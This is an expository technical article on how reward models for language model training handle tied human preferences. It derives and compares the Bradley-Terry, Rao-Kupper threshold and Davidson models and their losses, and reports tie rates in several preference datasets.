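# Tied preferences in reward model training: ordinal cutpoint losses, Bradley-Terry and Davidson

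## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and the "equal" answer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score or reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use these scores to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models learn from comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and names the better one. Annotators often find that neither is better, but the standard method uses a statistical model that allows only a win for one side or the other, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Statisticians extended it to include ties in 1967, and again in a different way in 1970. Since 2024, several groups have applied those extensions to language models.

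### From comparisons to a score

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) divides RLHF into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. They then ask people to compare pairs of its responses and fit the reward model to their judgments. In the last phase, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Because the reward model replaces human judges in this phase, a distortion in its scores carries over into the language model.

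The reward model usually starts out as a language model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) adds one linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the end of the response into a score. For the training data, NVIDIA planned to have three to five annotators judge each pair independently. Each annotator chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a reason. A further option covered pairs in which neither response was valid. Annotators had also rated each response separately on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which is a good argument for asking people to compare responses.

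Other comparisons come from volunteers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side and votes by pressing one of four buttons. Two of the buttons name a winner, a third records a tie, and the fourth, "both are bad", is for pairs in which neither answer will do. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

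### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

Two reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so a model of their answers has to deal in probabilities. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the first and second response to one prompt, and call d = r₁ − r₂ the reward difference. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength, e raised to the power of its score, and lets the first response win with a probability equal to its share of the total strength:

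P(first wins) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^r₁ leaves

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at d = 0. The second response wins with probability σ(−d), which equals 1 − σ(d).

To train the reward model, developers look for the network weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average over all comparisons of

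−ln σ(winner's score − loser's score)

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences, and indeed nothing more is going on.

Suppose the reward model scores the first response 1.5 and the second 0.7. Then d = 0.8, and the first response should win with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the annotator chose the first response, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 and its slope with respect to d is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, so a training step widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17 and the slope is 0.69, so the step narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large. The gradient that widens the gap shrinks as the winner pulls ahead but never reaches zero. At d = 4 the loss is still about 0.02.

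The loss depends only on the difference d. Scores of 101.5 and 100.7 give the same probability and the same loss as 1.5 and 0.7, and adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the fit, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons within prompts cannot establish that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1 on another. Where the items form a fixed list, statisticians remove the ambiguity by convention; *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores to sum to zero. The constant does no harm in RLHF, because the ideal outcome of the reinforcement learning phase weights each response by an exponential of its reward and then rescales the weights for each prompt to sum to one, which cancels the constant.

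Doubling both scores raises the difference d from 0.8 to 1.6 and the predicted chance of a win from 0.69 to 0.83. Under Bradley-Terry, the size of a reward difference therefore represents how reliably annotators would pick the same winner. Shrinking or inflating the differences changes the reward model's predictions, even if every ranking stays the same.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, uses the same loss without a separate reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains how. If a language model is the ideal product of the reinforcement learning phase, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under that model and its probability under a reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The coefficient β is the weight of the penalty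 for drifting from the reference model. The prompt term cancels in the reward difference d, which then goes into the loss −ln σ(d). DPO thus trains the language model directly on comparisons, with an implicit reward. The paper also notes that this expression for d does not depend on Bradley-Terry, so a model with a third outcome can replace Bradley-Terry.

### Why an even chance is not a tie

σ(d) and σ(−d) add up to 1 for every d, so a tie has probability zero whatever the scores are. Its loss, −ln 0, is infinite, so one cannot train on ties with this likelihood without modifying it.

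At d = 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that half the annotators will choose the first response, half will choose the second, and none will answer "equal", so d = 0 does not represent a tie. Suppose a hundred annotators compare a blunt answer with a gentle one and split fifty to fifty because their tastes differ. Another hundred compare two near-copies, and ninety answer "equal" while the other ten split evenly. The best Bradley-Terry fit to the decisive comparisons is d = 0 in both cases, so the model predicts an even split with no "equal" answers for both pairs, which is badly wrong for the near-copies.

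Near-copies occur in real data. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic, in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user; the other agrees to help and asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset scored the two only 0.0027 apart on average, yet the dataset records a winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset graded by OpenAI's GPT-4. Two responses to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois both received 8.5, but one is still labelled as preferred. If a reward model starts by scoring such a pair equally, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, with a slope of −0.5, so training pushes the scores apart even though the grader rated the responses equally.

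### How common ties are

Ties make up a sizeable part of most datasets where they have been counted. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of roughly 30–40% for three collections of arena votes, on text, search and image tasks. The figures below are not strictly comparable, because a tie can mean that a visitor pressed a tie button, that two separate grades matched, or that the ratings of annotators who disagreed averaged out to a tie.

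| Data | Who judged | Was "equal" on offer? | Share of ties | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | No; a tie is two identical grades | 17.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, binarized version | GPT-4 | No; a tie is two identical grades | 12.1% | Guo and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Site visitors | Yes | 29.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena log, May 2023 to August 2024 | Site visitors | Yes, next to "both are bad" | 18.7%, plus 17.0% "both are bad" | Chen and colleagues |
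| LMArena, SearchArena, VisionArena | Site visitors | Yes | About 30–40% in each | Tang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Contracted annotators | No; a tie is an average that rounds to zero | 22% | Wang and colleagues |

Much of the spread among the arena figures probably comes from whether they count the fourth button, "both are bad", as a tie. Ties and "both are bad" votes together make up 35.7% of the Chatbot Arena log, which is within the range that Tang and colleagues give for draws. Tie votes alone make up about half of that. The choice also affects how stable the rate is. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. Tie rates are lower still when calculated for each pair of models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among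 Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, with one pair in ten above 22.9%.

### What developers do with ties

Many data collections try to prevent "equal" answers. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had no "equal" option, because NVIDIA's researchers wanted them to choose a side and look harder at small differences. The researchers cite earlier work at Anthropic and Meta for this design. Ties still arose when they combined the annotations. For each pair, they averaged the three annotations closest to one another and rounded the result, so two votes for "slightly better" on one side and one on the other come out as zero. They excluded those pairs as low-confidence labels that might add noise, and 7,118 of the 9,125 comparisons remained.

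For its next release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons using the same choice of verdicts and the same kind of averaging. It published the pairs that average to zero but left them out of reward model training. Leaving out such pairs does not appear to ruin reward models, since a model trained in part on the filtered HelpSteer2 comparisons led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 with a score of 94.1. But every RewardBench item consists of a chosen and a rejected response, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a tie.

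Discarding ties is a long-standing practice by the field's standards. According to the DPO paper by Chen and colleagues, which cites the 2024 Llama 3 report, Meta kept only pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" for DPO training and dropped pairs of similar responses. For Qwen2, a language model released the same year, the developers sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, which avoids most near-ties.

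Recent work outside chatbots is less uniform. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to train a world model (a network that predicts how an environment will change), excludes tied pairs by default. When it tested giving each tie a target of 0.5 instead, the differences were small and inconsistent. *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, turns each suitable tie into two training examples with opposite winners, on the theory that the two images have different strengths. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that has a tie outcome, because Bradley-Terry often left sizeable reward differences between tied videos. For language models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also models a middle answer, which covers responses that the annotator finds about equal or cannot decide between.

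A developer who keeps ties as a third answer needs a third probability. It has to depend on the reward difference d, since the comparisons identify nothing else about the two scores. Presumably it should be highest when the scores are close and fall as they separate, but many curves fit that description. Which curve should a model use for "equal", and does the choice change the learned reward enough to matter?

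## Ties as a threshold on the reward difference

Statisticians first derived a curve for the probability of "equal" by modeling how a judge compares two samples. The judge perceives the difference between them with some error, and answers "equal" when the perceived difference is below a threshold. This threshold is the only parameter added to the Bradley-Terry model, and it determines the whole curve.

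### From a perceived difference to three answers

Suppose an annotator reads two responses whose reward difference is d. Haste, mood and personal taste add a random error ε, so the annotator perceives d + ε. If d + ε is above a positive number c, the annotator answers "first". If it is below −c, the annotator answers "second". Otherwise, the annotator answers "equal". Statisticians call the boundaries −c and c cutpoints.

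To get probabilities from this rule, we need a distribution for ε. Bradley-Terry corresponds to the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on zero. Under this distribution, the probability that ε is at most t is σ(t).

The answer "first" requires ε to be greater than c − d, which has probability 1 − σ(c − d). Since 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x),

P(first) = σ(d − c)

The answer "second" requires ε to be less than −c − d, so

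P(second) = σ(−d − c)

"Equal" takes whatever probability is left:

P(equal) = 1 − σ(−d − c) − σ(d − c) = σ(d + c) − σ(d − c)

Over a common denominator, the top of this difference is e^(−d) (e^c − e^(−c)) and the bottom is e^(−d) (e^c + e^(−c) + e^d + e^(−d)). The factor e^(−d) cancels. In terms of the hyperbolic functions sinh x = (e^x − e^(−x))/2 and cosh x = (e^x + e^(−x))/2, what remains is

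P(equal) = sinh c / (cosh c + cosh d)

Only cosh d depends on the scores. It is smallest at d = 0 and has the same value at d and −d, so the tie probability is highest when the scores are equal, at (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1), and falls by the same amount whichever score is higher. Once the difference is large, each additional point divides the tie probability by about e, or 2.7.

Setting c = 0 makes sinh c zero. Ties vanish, the other two probabilities become σ(d) and σ(−d), and the model is Bradley-Terry again.

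With c = ln 3, or about 1.10, the probabilities come out as follows.

| d | P(first) | P(equal) | P(second) | P(first) under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.982 |

The first response needs a lead of c to win half of the time. "Equal" is the most probable answer only while d is between −0.85 and 0.85. This range shrinks as c decreases and disappears at c = ln 2 (about 0.69), where two equal scores give each of the three answers a probability of one third. Below that value, "equal" is never the most probable answer, even though the model can still predict the overall share of ties quite accurately.

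*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives one motivation for logistic errors. It treats the quality of each response as random. If the two qualities vary independently and each follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of fixed shape, the probability that one response has the higher quality is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, because the difference between the two qualities has a logistic error.

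The model assumes annotator noise follows a standard logistic distribution, whose standard deviation of about 1.8 sets the scale of both d and c. If the noise doubled but annotators kept the same threshold, the fitted d and c would both halve.

### Rao and Kupper's threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper published this model in 1967 in a different notation. Write λ₁ = e^r₁ and λ₂ = e^r₂ for the strengths of the two responses, and θ = e^c. Since σ(d − c) = 1/(1 + e^(c − d)), multiplying the top and the bottom by λ₁ gives

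P(first) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + θλ₂)

and, with the responses exchanged,

P(second) = λ₂ / (θλ₁ + λ₂)

In the same way, σ(d + c) = θλ₁ / (θλ₁ + λ₂). Subtracting P(first) from this leaves

P(equal) = (θ² − 1) λ₁λ₂ / ((λ₁ + θλ₂)(θλ₁ + λ₂))

These are the Rao-Kupper formulas. Every step can be reversed, so the Rao-Kupper model is the same as the three-answer model with logistic errors and cutpoints −c and c, where c = ln θ. The parameter θ acts as a handicap, because each response has to compete against θ times the other's strength to win. If neither response wins, the result is a tie.

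The argument behind the formulas was also about perception. As Chen and colleagues recount in their DPO paper, Rao and Kupper started from an integral form of the Bradley-Terry probability:

P(first wins) = ¼ ∫ sech²(y/2) dy, with y running from −d to infinity

Here sech is 1/cosh, and ¼ sech²(y/2) is the density of the logistic distribution. The integral is therefore the probability that ε exceeds −d, which means that the perceived difference is above zero. This assumes that a judge can detect any difference, however small. Rao and Kupper objected that a judge's "sense of perception is not sharp enough" for that, and raised the lower limit of the integral from −d to −d + c.

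The threshold dates back at least to *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a 1959 thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, in which the judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two sensations lies between −t and t. The thesis criticizes some methods of the time for not letting judges declare ties, and others for ignoring ties or dividing them between the two items, equally or at random, and reward modelling today treats ties in much the same ways.

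### Other error curves and McCullagh's general model

The logistic curve is one option among many. Put the three answers in order, from "second" through "equal" to "first", and let F(t) be the probability that the error is at most t. Then

P(answer at or below level k) = F(k-th cutpoint − d)

With cutpoints −c and c, the probability of "second" is F(−c − d), the probability of "second" or "equal" is F(c − d), and the probability of "equal" is therefore F(c − d) − F(−c − d). This is a cumulative-link model, which McCullagh described in general form in 1980. It allows any number of ordered answers, and the score can depend on any features of the case. When F is the logistic curve, the model is an ordered logit, also called "proportional odds" or "cumulative logit" (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2017, *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*).

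Paired comparisons had their own version long before reward models. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) derives one from random utilities and includes models with ties as special cases. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, sets out how the older models fit together. With logistic errors, two answers give Bradley-Terry and three give Rao-Kupper. With normal errors, two answers give the Thurstone-Mosteller model and three give a model that Glenn and David published in 1960:

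P(first) = Φ(d − c), P(second) = Φ(−d − c), P(equal) = Φ(d + c) − Φ(d − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Statisticians call this the probit version. The label fits the early work only loosely, because the 1959 thesis, to get round a difficulty with correlated data, replaced the normal curve with an "angular response law". According to *A comparison of two scaling procedures in paired-comparison experiments involving ties*, this means converting proportions to a scale with arc sines instead of normal deviates.

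Agresti also explains why the cutpoints are symmetric. If the order of the two items has no effect, exchanging them must exchange the probabilities of "first" and "second", so the boundaries must be −c and c. Annotators who favour whichever response they read first would violate this assumption.

Logistic and normal errors gave similar results when Agresti compared them on an experiment that Rao and Kupper, Glenn and David, and Davidson had all used to illustrate their models. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, on a seven-point scale from strong preference for one brand, through no preference, to strong preference for the other. Both versions fitted well. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which should be near 53 here for a good model, was 49.8 with logistic errors and 54.8 with normal errors. The estimated gap between the best and worst ribbons was 1.94 on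 the logistic scale and 1.10 on the normal scale, but dividing the logistic estimate by about 1.8 to match the scales gives 1.07. The dataset has only 300 judgements, and Agresti warns that judgements by the same secretary may not be independent.

The innermost cutpoints in the logistic fit were −0.37 and 0.37. In a cumulative-link model, merging neighbouring answers only removes the cutpoints between them, so merging all the grades of preference on each side leaves a Rao-Kupper model with c = 0.37. This model predicts "no preference" 18% of the time for two equally good ribbons. The secretaries gave that answer in 43 of the 300 comparisons, or 14%, but most of the pairs were not evenly matched.

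The curves diverge when d is large, as it can be for a neural network's scores. With c = ln 3 and the same spread for both curves, an annotator at d = 8 picks the weaker response about once in 9,000 comparisons under logistic errors and about once in 4 million under normal errors. A careless click on such a pair would therefore produce a much larger loss under the probit model, which is a fair reason to prefer the logistic curve for crowd-sourced labels.

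A more serious limitation of both versions is that they use one value of c for every pair. In the earlier example, the blunt and gentle answers never tied, and the near-copies tied 90% of the time. The best fit puts d at 0 for both pairs, so the model predicts 45% ties for each. Adding a tie outcome corrects the average tie rate but still does not distinguish the two cases.

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) ranks recommender systems with a more flexible model, a generalised Rao-Kupper model in which each pair of systems has its own threshold and the errors are normal and may be correlated. This suits a short list of systems that are compared with one another many times. In reward model training, most pairs appear once or a few times, so a network would have to predict the threshold from the text.

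### One formula under several names

In 2024, three groups brought the Rao-Kupper formula to language model training, each with its own notation. The table expresses their symbols in terms of c and also includes two papers from 2026.

| Work | Name for the model or method | Parameter | Relation to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry model with ties (BTT) | θ, at least 1 | θ = e^c |
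| Guo and colleagues | Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry (TOBT) | α and φ | α = c, φ = e^c |
| Chen and colleagues | DPO-RK | α and ν | α = c, ν = e^c |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Ordered logit, with one level of preference on each side | Thresholds ζ₋₁ and ζ₁ | ζ₋₁ = −c, ζ₁ = c |
| *Consistency Is Not Validity* | Rao-Kupper formulation | ν, above 1 | ν = e^c |

Liu and colleagues present BTT as Rao and Kupper's model and use its formulas unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe TOBT as a new model inspired by Rao and Kupper. They insert a "buffer", α, into the limits of the same integral and get the 1967 win and tie probabilities with φ in place of θ. Chen and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper probabilities in DPO, where d is the implicit reward difference, and write the probability of a win as σ(d − α). Afsharrad and colleagues allow several degrees of preference, and the three-answer formula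 is the smallest case of their model if the two thresholds are symmetric.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the formula at a different stage. It runs a tournament among a language model's arguments on moral questions, in which some matches end in ties. It then fits the Rao-Kupper model to the results to estimate each argument's strength. That strength, minus a length penalty, is the reward in reinforcement learning.

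The papers differ more in their constants than in their formulas. Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched responses tie half of the time, so they set ν = 3, which corresponds to c = ln 3 in the worked example. Guo and colleagues set α = 0.5, which gives an evenly matched pair a 24% chance of a tie and each response a 38% chance of winning. Because 0.5 is below ln 2, a tie is never the most probable outcome in their setting. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, use their model to classify pairs as wins or ties by choosing the most probable outcome.

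The papers also differ on what the parameter represents. Guo and colleagues interpret α as capturing the uncertainty and noise in the strengths. The derivation suggests a different reading, in which ε is the noise and α is the width of the band within which the annotator answers "equal". Noisier annotators with an unchanged threshold would have a smaller α and would tie less often on evenly matched pairs, because their errors would more often push the perceived difference outside the band.

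### The ordinal cross-entropy loss

To train a reward model on all three answers, developers can minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer:

- for "first", −ln σ(d − c)
- for "second", −ln σ(−d − c)
- for "equal", −ln [σ(d + c) − σ(d − c)]

This is the three-answer ordinal cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy is the same as in any classifier. The loss is called ordinal because the probabilities of all three answers are computed from a single difference d, whereas an ordinary three-way classifier computes a separate score for each answer.

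With a threshold of c = ln 3 and a reward difference of d = 1, the loss is 0.74 if the label is "first", 0.88 if it is "equal" and 2.21 if it is "second". At d = 4, the losses are 0.05, 3.08 and 5.10. So when the reward model scores the first response much higher, a recorded tie gives a high loss, and a recorded win for the second response gives an even higher one. This ordering follows from the probabilities, so the developer doesn't have to choose any weights to produce it.

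The loss for a tie has a second form, which Chen and colleagues use:

−ln σ(d − c) − ln σ(−d − c) − ln(e^(2c) − 1)

The first two terms are the losses for a win by the first response and a win by the second. If c is fixed, the last term is a constant, so training on a tie amounts to training on one win for each side, both with the handicap. EditReward, a reward model for image editing, similarly turns a tie into two examples with opposite winners. If c is also trained, the last term is needed, because the first two always decrease as c gets smaller.

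The name "ordinal cross-entropy" is not well established for paired comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues call the loss the negative log-likelihood, and Pedregosa and colleagues call its general form the cumulative link loss. Several other losses for ordered answers have similar names but work differently. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses "ordinal" to describe a distribution over the quality of a single response.

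The all-threshold loss, which Afsharrad and colleagues also use for reward models, is the most similar to the ordinal cross-entropy. Pedregosa and colleagues define it as the sum of one binary loss per cutpoint. With logistic losses, the loss for a tie is −ln σ(d + c) − ln σ(c − d), which differs from the ordinal cross-entropy only by a constant if c is fixed. The loss for a win by the first response is −ln σ(d − c) − ln σ(d + c). The second term, which the ordinal cross-entropy lacks, also favours a larger d. The all-threshold loss penalises answers on the wrong side of a boundary without assuming any probabilities for the answers.

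Other losses weight each error by its distance from the recorded answer. *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions* (Zhang, Heffernan and Lan, 2023) uses one of these, the ordinal log loss, to predict the grades that teachers give. For each wrong grade, the loss multiplies −ln(1 − predicted probability) by the distance from the true grade, then sums the results. If the true grade is 1, probability placed on a 5 therefore has four times the weight of probability placed on a 2. Replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised the best model's agreement with the teachers from 0.631 to 0.641, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

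Such a small gain may be worth having when large grading errors are the main concern, but the weights distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose annotators answer "first", "equal" and "second" in 25%, 50% and 25% of cases. The ordinal cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the model predicts exactly these shares. The ordinal log loss is lowest at 20%, 60% and 20%, because "equal" is never more than one step from the recorded answer, so the loss penalizes it less. A reward model trained with this loss would overestimate how often annotators answer "equal".

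### How the threshold changes the odds of winning

A threshold also changes the balance between the two decisive answers. Under Bradley-Terry, the ratio of P(first) to P(second) is e^d, which is 2.7 at d = 1. In the Rao-Kupper model it is

(1 + e^(c + d)) / (1 + e^(c − d))

At d = 1 and c = ln 3, this ratio is 4.4, so the stronger response wins 81% of the decisive comparisons instead of 73%. As c grows, the ratio rises towards e^(2d), or 7.4. This makes sense because a judge with a threshold picks a winner only when the perceived difference is large, and so picks the weaker response less often.

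Agresti points to a different ratio that does not depend on c. The odds of "first" against the other two answers together are e^(d − c), and the odds of "second" against the other two are e^(−d − c). Dividing the first by the second gives e^(2d), so a developer can estimate d for a pair with many judgements from the three counts alone.

Researchers disagree about whether the ratio of the two win probabilities should depend on the threshold. Luce's choice axiom requires this ratio to equal the ratio of the strengths, λ₁/λ₂ = e^d, however many ties there are. The Rao-Kupper model violates the axiom, as Chen and colleagues note. Davidson started from the axiom in 1970 and arrived at a different curve for ties.

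## Davidson's model: ties without a threshold

Davidson derives his model from a general rule about choices, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, and one assumption about how often ties occur. The derivation uses neither a noisy judge nor a threshold. Like the Rao-Kupper model, Davidson's has one extra parameter, but its curve for "equal" is noticeably different.

### From the choice axiom to three probabilities

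Luce's choice axiom applies when a person picks one item from a set. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains that the axiom implies each item has a positive strength, and the person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the set's total strength. The odds between two items then depend only on their own strengths. If diners order soup twice as often as salad, adding pasta to the menu may reduce orders of both, but diners will still order soup twice as often as salad.

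Davidson applied this rule to the answer "equal". Allowing it may take answers away from "first" and "second", but the odds between those two must stay as they are in Bradley-Terry:

P(first) / P(second) = λ₁ / λ₂ = e^d

This leaves the tie probability open. Davidson thought it desirable, as Chen and colleagues recount, for ties to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

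P(equal) = 2ν √(P(first) × P(second))

The tie parameter ν is zero or more. To solve for the probabilities, write p for P(second). Then P(first) is p e^d and P(equal) is 2ν p e^(d/2). The three must sum to 1, so p = 1 / (1 + e^d + 2ν e^(d/2)). Multiplying the top and the bottom by e^(−d/2) gives all three a common denominator:

- P(first) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
- P(second) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
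- P(equal) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

The two exponentials in the denominator add up to 2 cosh(d/2), so the last line shortens to

P(equal) = ν / (ν + cosh(d/2))

Evenly matched responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), and ties become rarer as d moves away from zero. When ν = 0, the model is Bradley-Terry.

If the model used the ordinary average of the two win probabilities instead of their geometric mean, every pair would be equally likely to tie, however far apart the scores were.

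The model can be implemented as a three-way softmax. The scores for "first" and "second" are r₁ and r₂, and the score for "equal" is their midpoint plus a constant, (r₁ + r₂)/2 + ln 2ν.

When a pair has many judgements, dividing the number of ties by the geometric mean of the two win counts gives an estimate of 2ν. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reproduces the answers of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities in pairs, with the option of no preference. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference, so the estimate is 26/√(186 × 91) = 0.20. London against Stockholm is much more lopsided, at 250 to 34 with 19 ties, but gives almost the same estimate, 0.21. However, Paris and St. Gallen give 0.14, and Milan and Barcelona give 0.57, a difference too large to be due to chance. Using one ν for all pairs is therefore as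 restrictive as using one c. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, relax this restriction by giving each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot.

Papers define the tie parameter differently, so its values can't be compared across papers without checking the definition. Chen and colleagues write 2ν, as above. Ameli and colleagues drop the 2, which makes their ν twice as large, and Firth and colleagues do the same but call the parameter δ. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) replaces 2ν with e^ν. With the parameter set to 1, evenly matched responses tie 50% of the time under 2ν, 33% under ν or δ, and 58% under e^ν.

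### Whether there is a winner, and which response it is

Leave out the ties, and the first response's share of the decisive comparisons is

e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)) = σ(d)

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever the value of ν. In the Rao-Kupper model, by contrast, the share rises with the threshold.

Davidson's model therefore splits into two steps. The first settles whether there is a winner at all, which has probability

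P(winner) = cosh(d/2) / (ν + cosh(d/2)) = σ(ln cosh(d/2) − ln ν)

The second settles which response wins, with probability σ(d) for the first. Multiplying the two gives P(first) = P(winner) × σ(d).

The loss splits in the same way. A decisive comparison adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus −ln P(winner), and a tie adds −ln P(equal). A developer could train a reward model on decisive comparisons alone, freeze it, and then fit ν to get tie probabilities. Fitting the reward model and ν together on all comparisons would generally give different scores, because whether there is a winner also gives information about the size of d.

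Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) use the same two steps for a different purpose in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. They ask a language model how two documents, such as two cover letters, differ. For each feature, such as years of experience, they record whether the language model mentions it and which document it rates higher. If d is the difference between the documents' scores on a feature, the probability of a mention is σ(ln(2 cosh d) + γ), where γ is a baseline for that feature. When the language model mentions the feature, it rates the first document higher with probability σ(d), apart from a correction for presentation order.

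This would be Davidson's model, with non-mentions as ties, if it had cosh(d/2) in place of cosh d. With cosh d, the probability of a non-mention falls at the rate e^(−d), the same rate as for Rao-Kupper ties, although the odds between the two documents still obey Luce's axiom. The axiom alone therefore does not determine how quickly ties disappear. In Davidson's model, the rate follows from the geometric mean. Using cosh d also makes the negative log-likelihood non-convex, so it may have several local minima, whereas Davidson's loss is convex in the scores and ln ν.

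### Two ordinal models with different links

Davidson's model may look less ordinal than Rao and Kupper's, since it has no cutpoints on a noisy difference. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) lists the Rao-Kupper model as a case of the cumulative-link model and describes Davidson's as an alternative way of parameterising ties. But take the log odds of neighbouring answers:

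ln [P(first) / P(equal)] = d/2 − ln 2ν

ln [P(equal) / P(second)] = d/2 + ln 2ν

Both log-odds are straight lines in d with slope 1/2. Each extra point of reward difference multiplies the odds of "first" against "equal", and of "equal" against "second", by √e, or about 1.65. The answers are in order, with "equal" in the middle, and a higher d always shifts probability towards "first".

Statisticians call this an adjacent-categories logit. Agresti describes it alongside the cumulative-link model, and d is twice the difference in merit between the two items on his scale. Cattelan states that with three possible answers, the adjacent-categories logit is Davidson's model and the cumulative logit is Rao and Kupper's.

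The choice is between two ordinal links, which differ in the odds they make linear. The cumulative logit uses the odds of "first" against "equal" and "second" combined. The adjacent-categories logit compares "first" with "equal" and leaves out "second". Agresti finds the adjacent-categories logit simpler to interpret because it refers to single answers. Both links fit his typewriter ribbon data about equally well.

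The equivalence is easy to miss. Linacre (1995), in *Paired comparisons with ties*, criticised Davidson's tie rule and proposed a replacement in which the log odds of a win against a tie are B − T and those of a tie against a loss are B + T. Here B is the difference in desirability between the items and T sets how common ties are. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

P(equal)² / (P(first) × P(second)) = e^(2T)

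which is Davidson's rule again, with 2ν = e^T. Linacre's example was a trial of four anaesthetic creams, two of them placebos, in which patients tried one cream before the other. To allow for the order, he added a constant to both log odds, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. The same device could absorb an annotator's leaning towards whichever response comes first.

No model that applies a fixed threshold to a noisy difference can reproduce Davidson's probabilities, whatever distribution the noise has. In a threshold model, P(second) and P(second) + P(equal) are the same curve in d, shifted by 2c. In Davidson's model, when d is large, P(second) shrinks in proportion to e^(−d), while P(second) + P(equal) shrinks in proportion to e^(−d/2). Shifting a curve doesn't change its exponential rate of decay, so these two curves cannot be shifted copies of each other.

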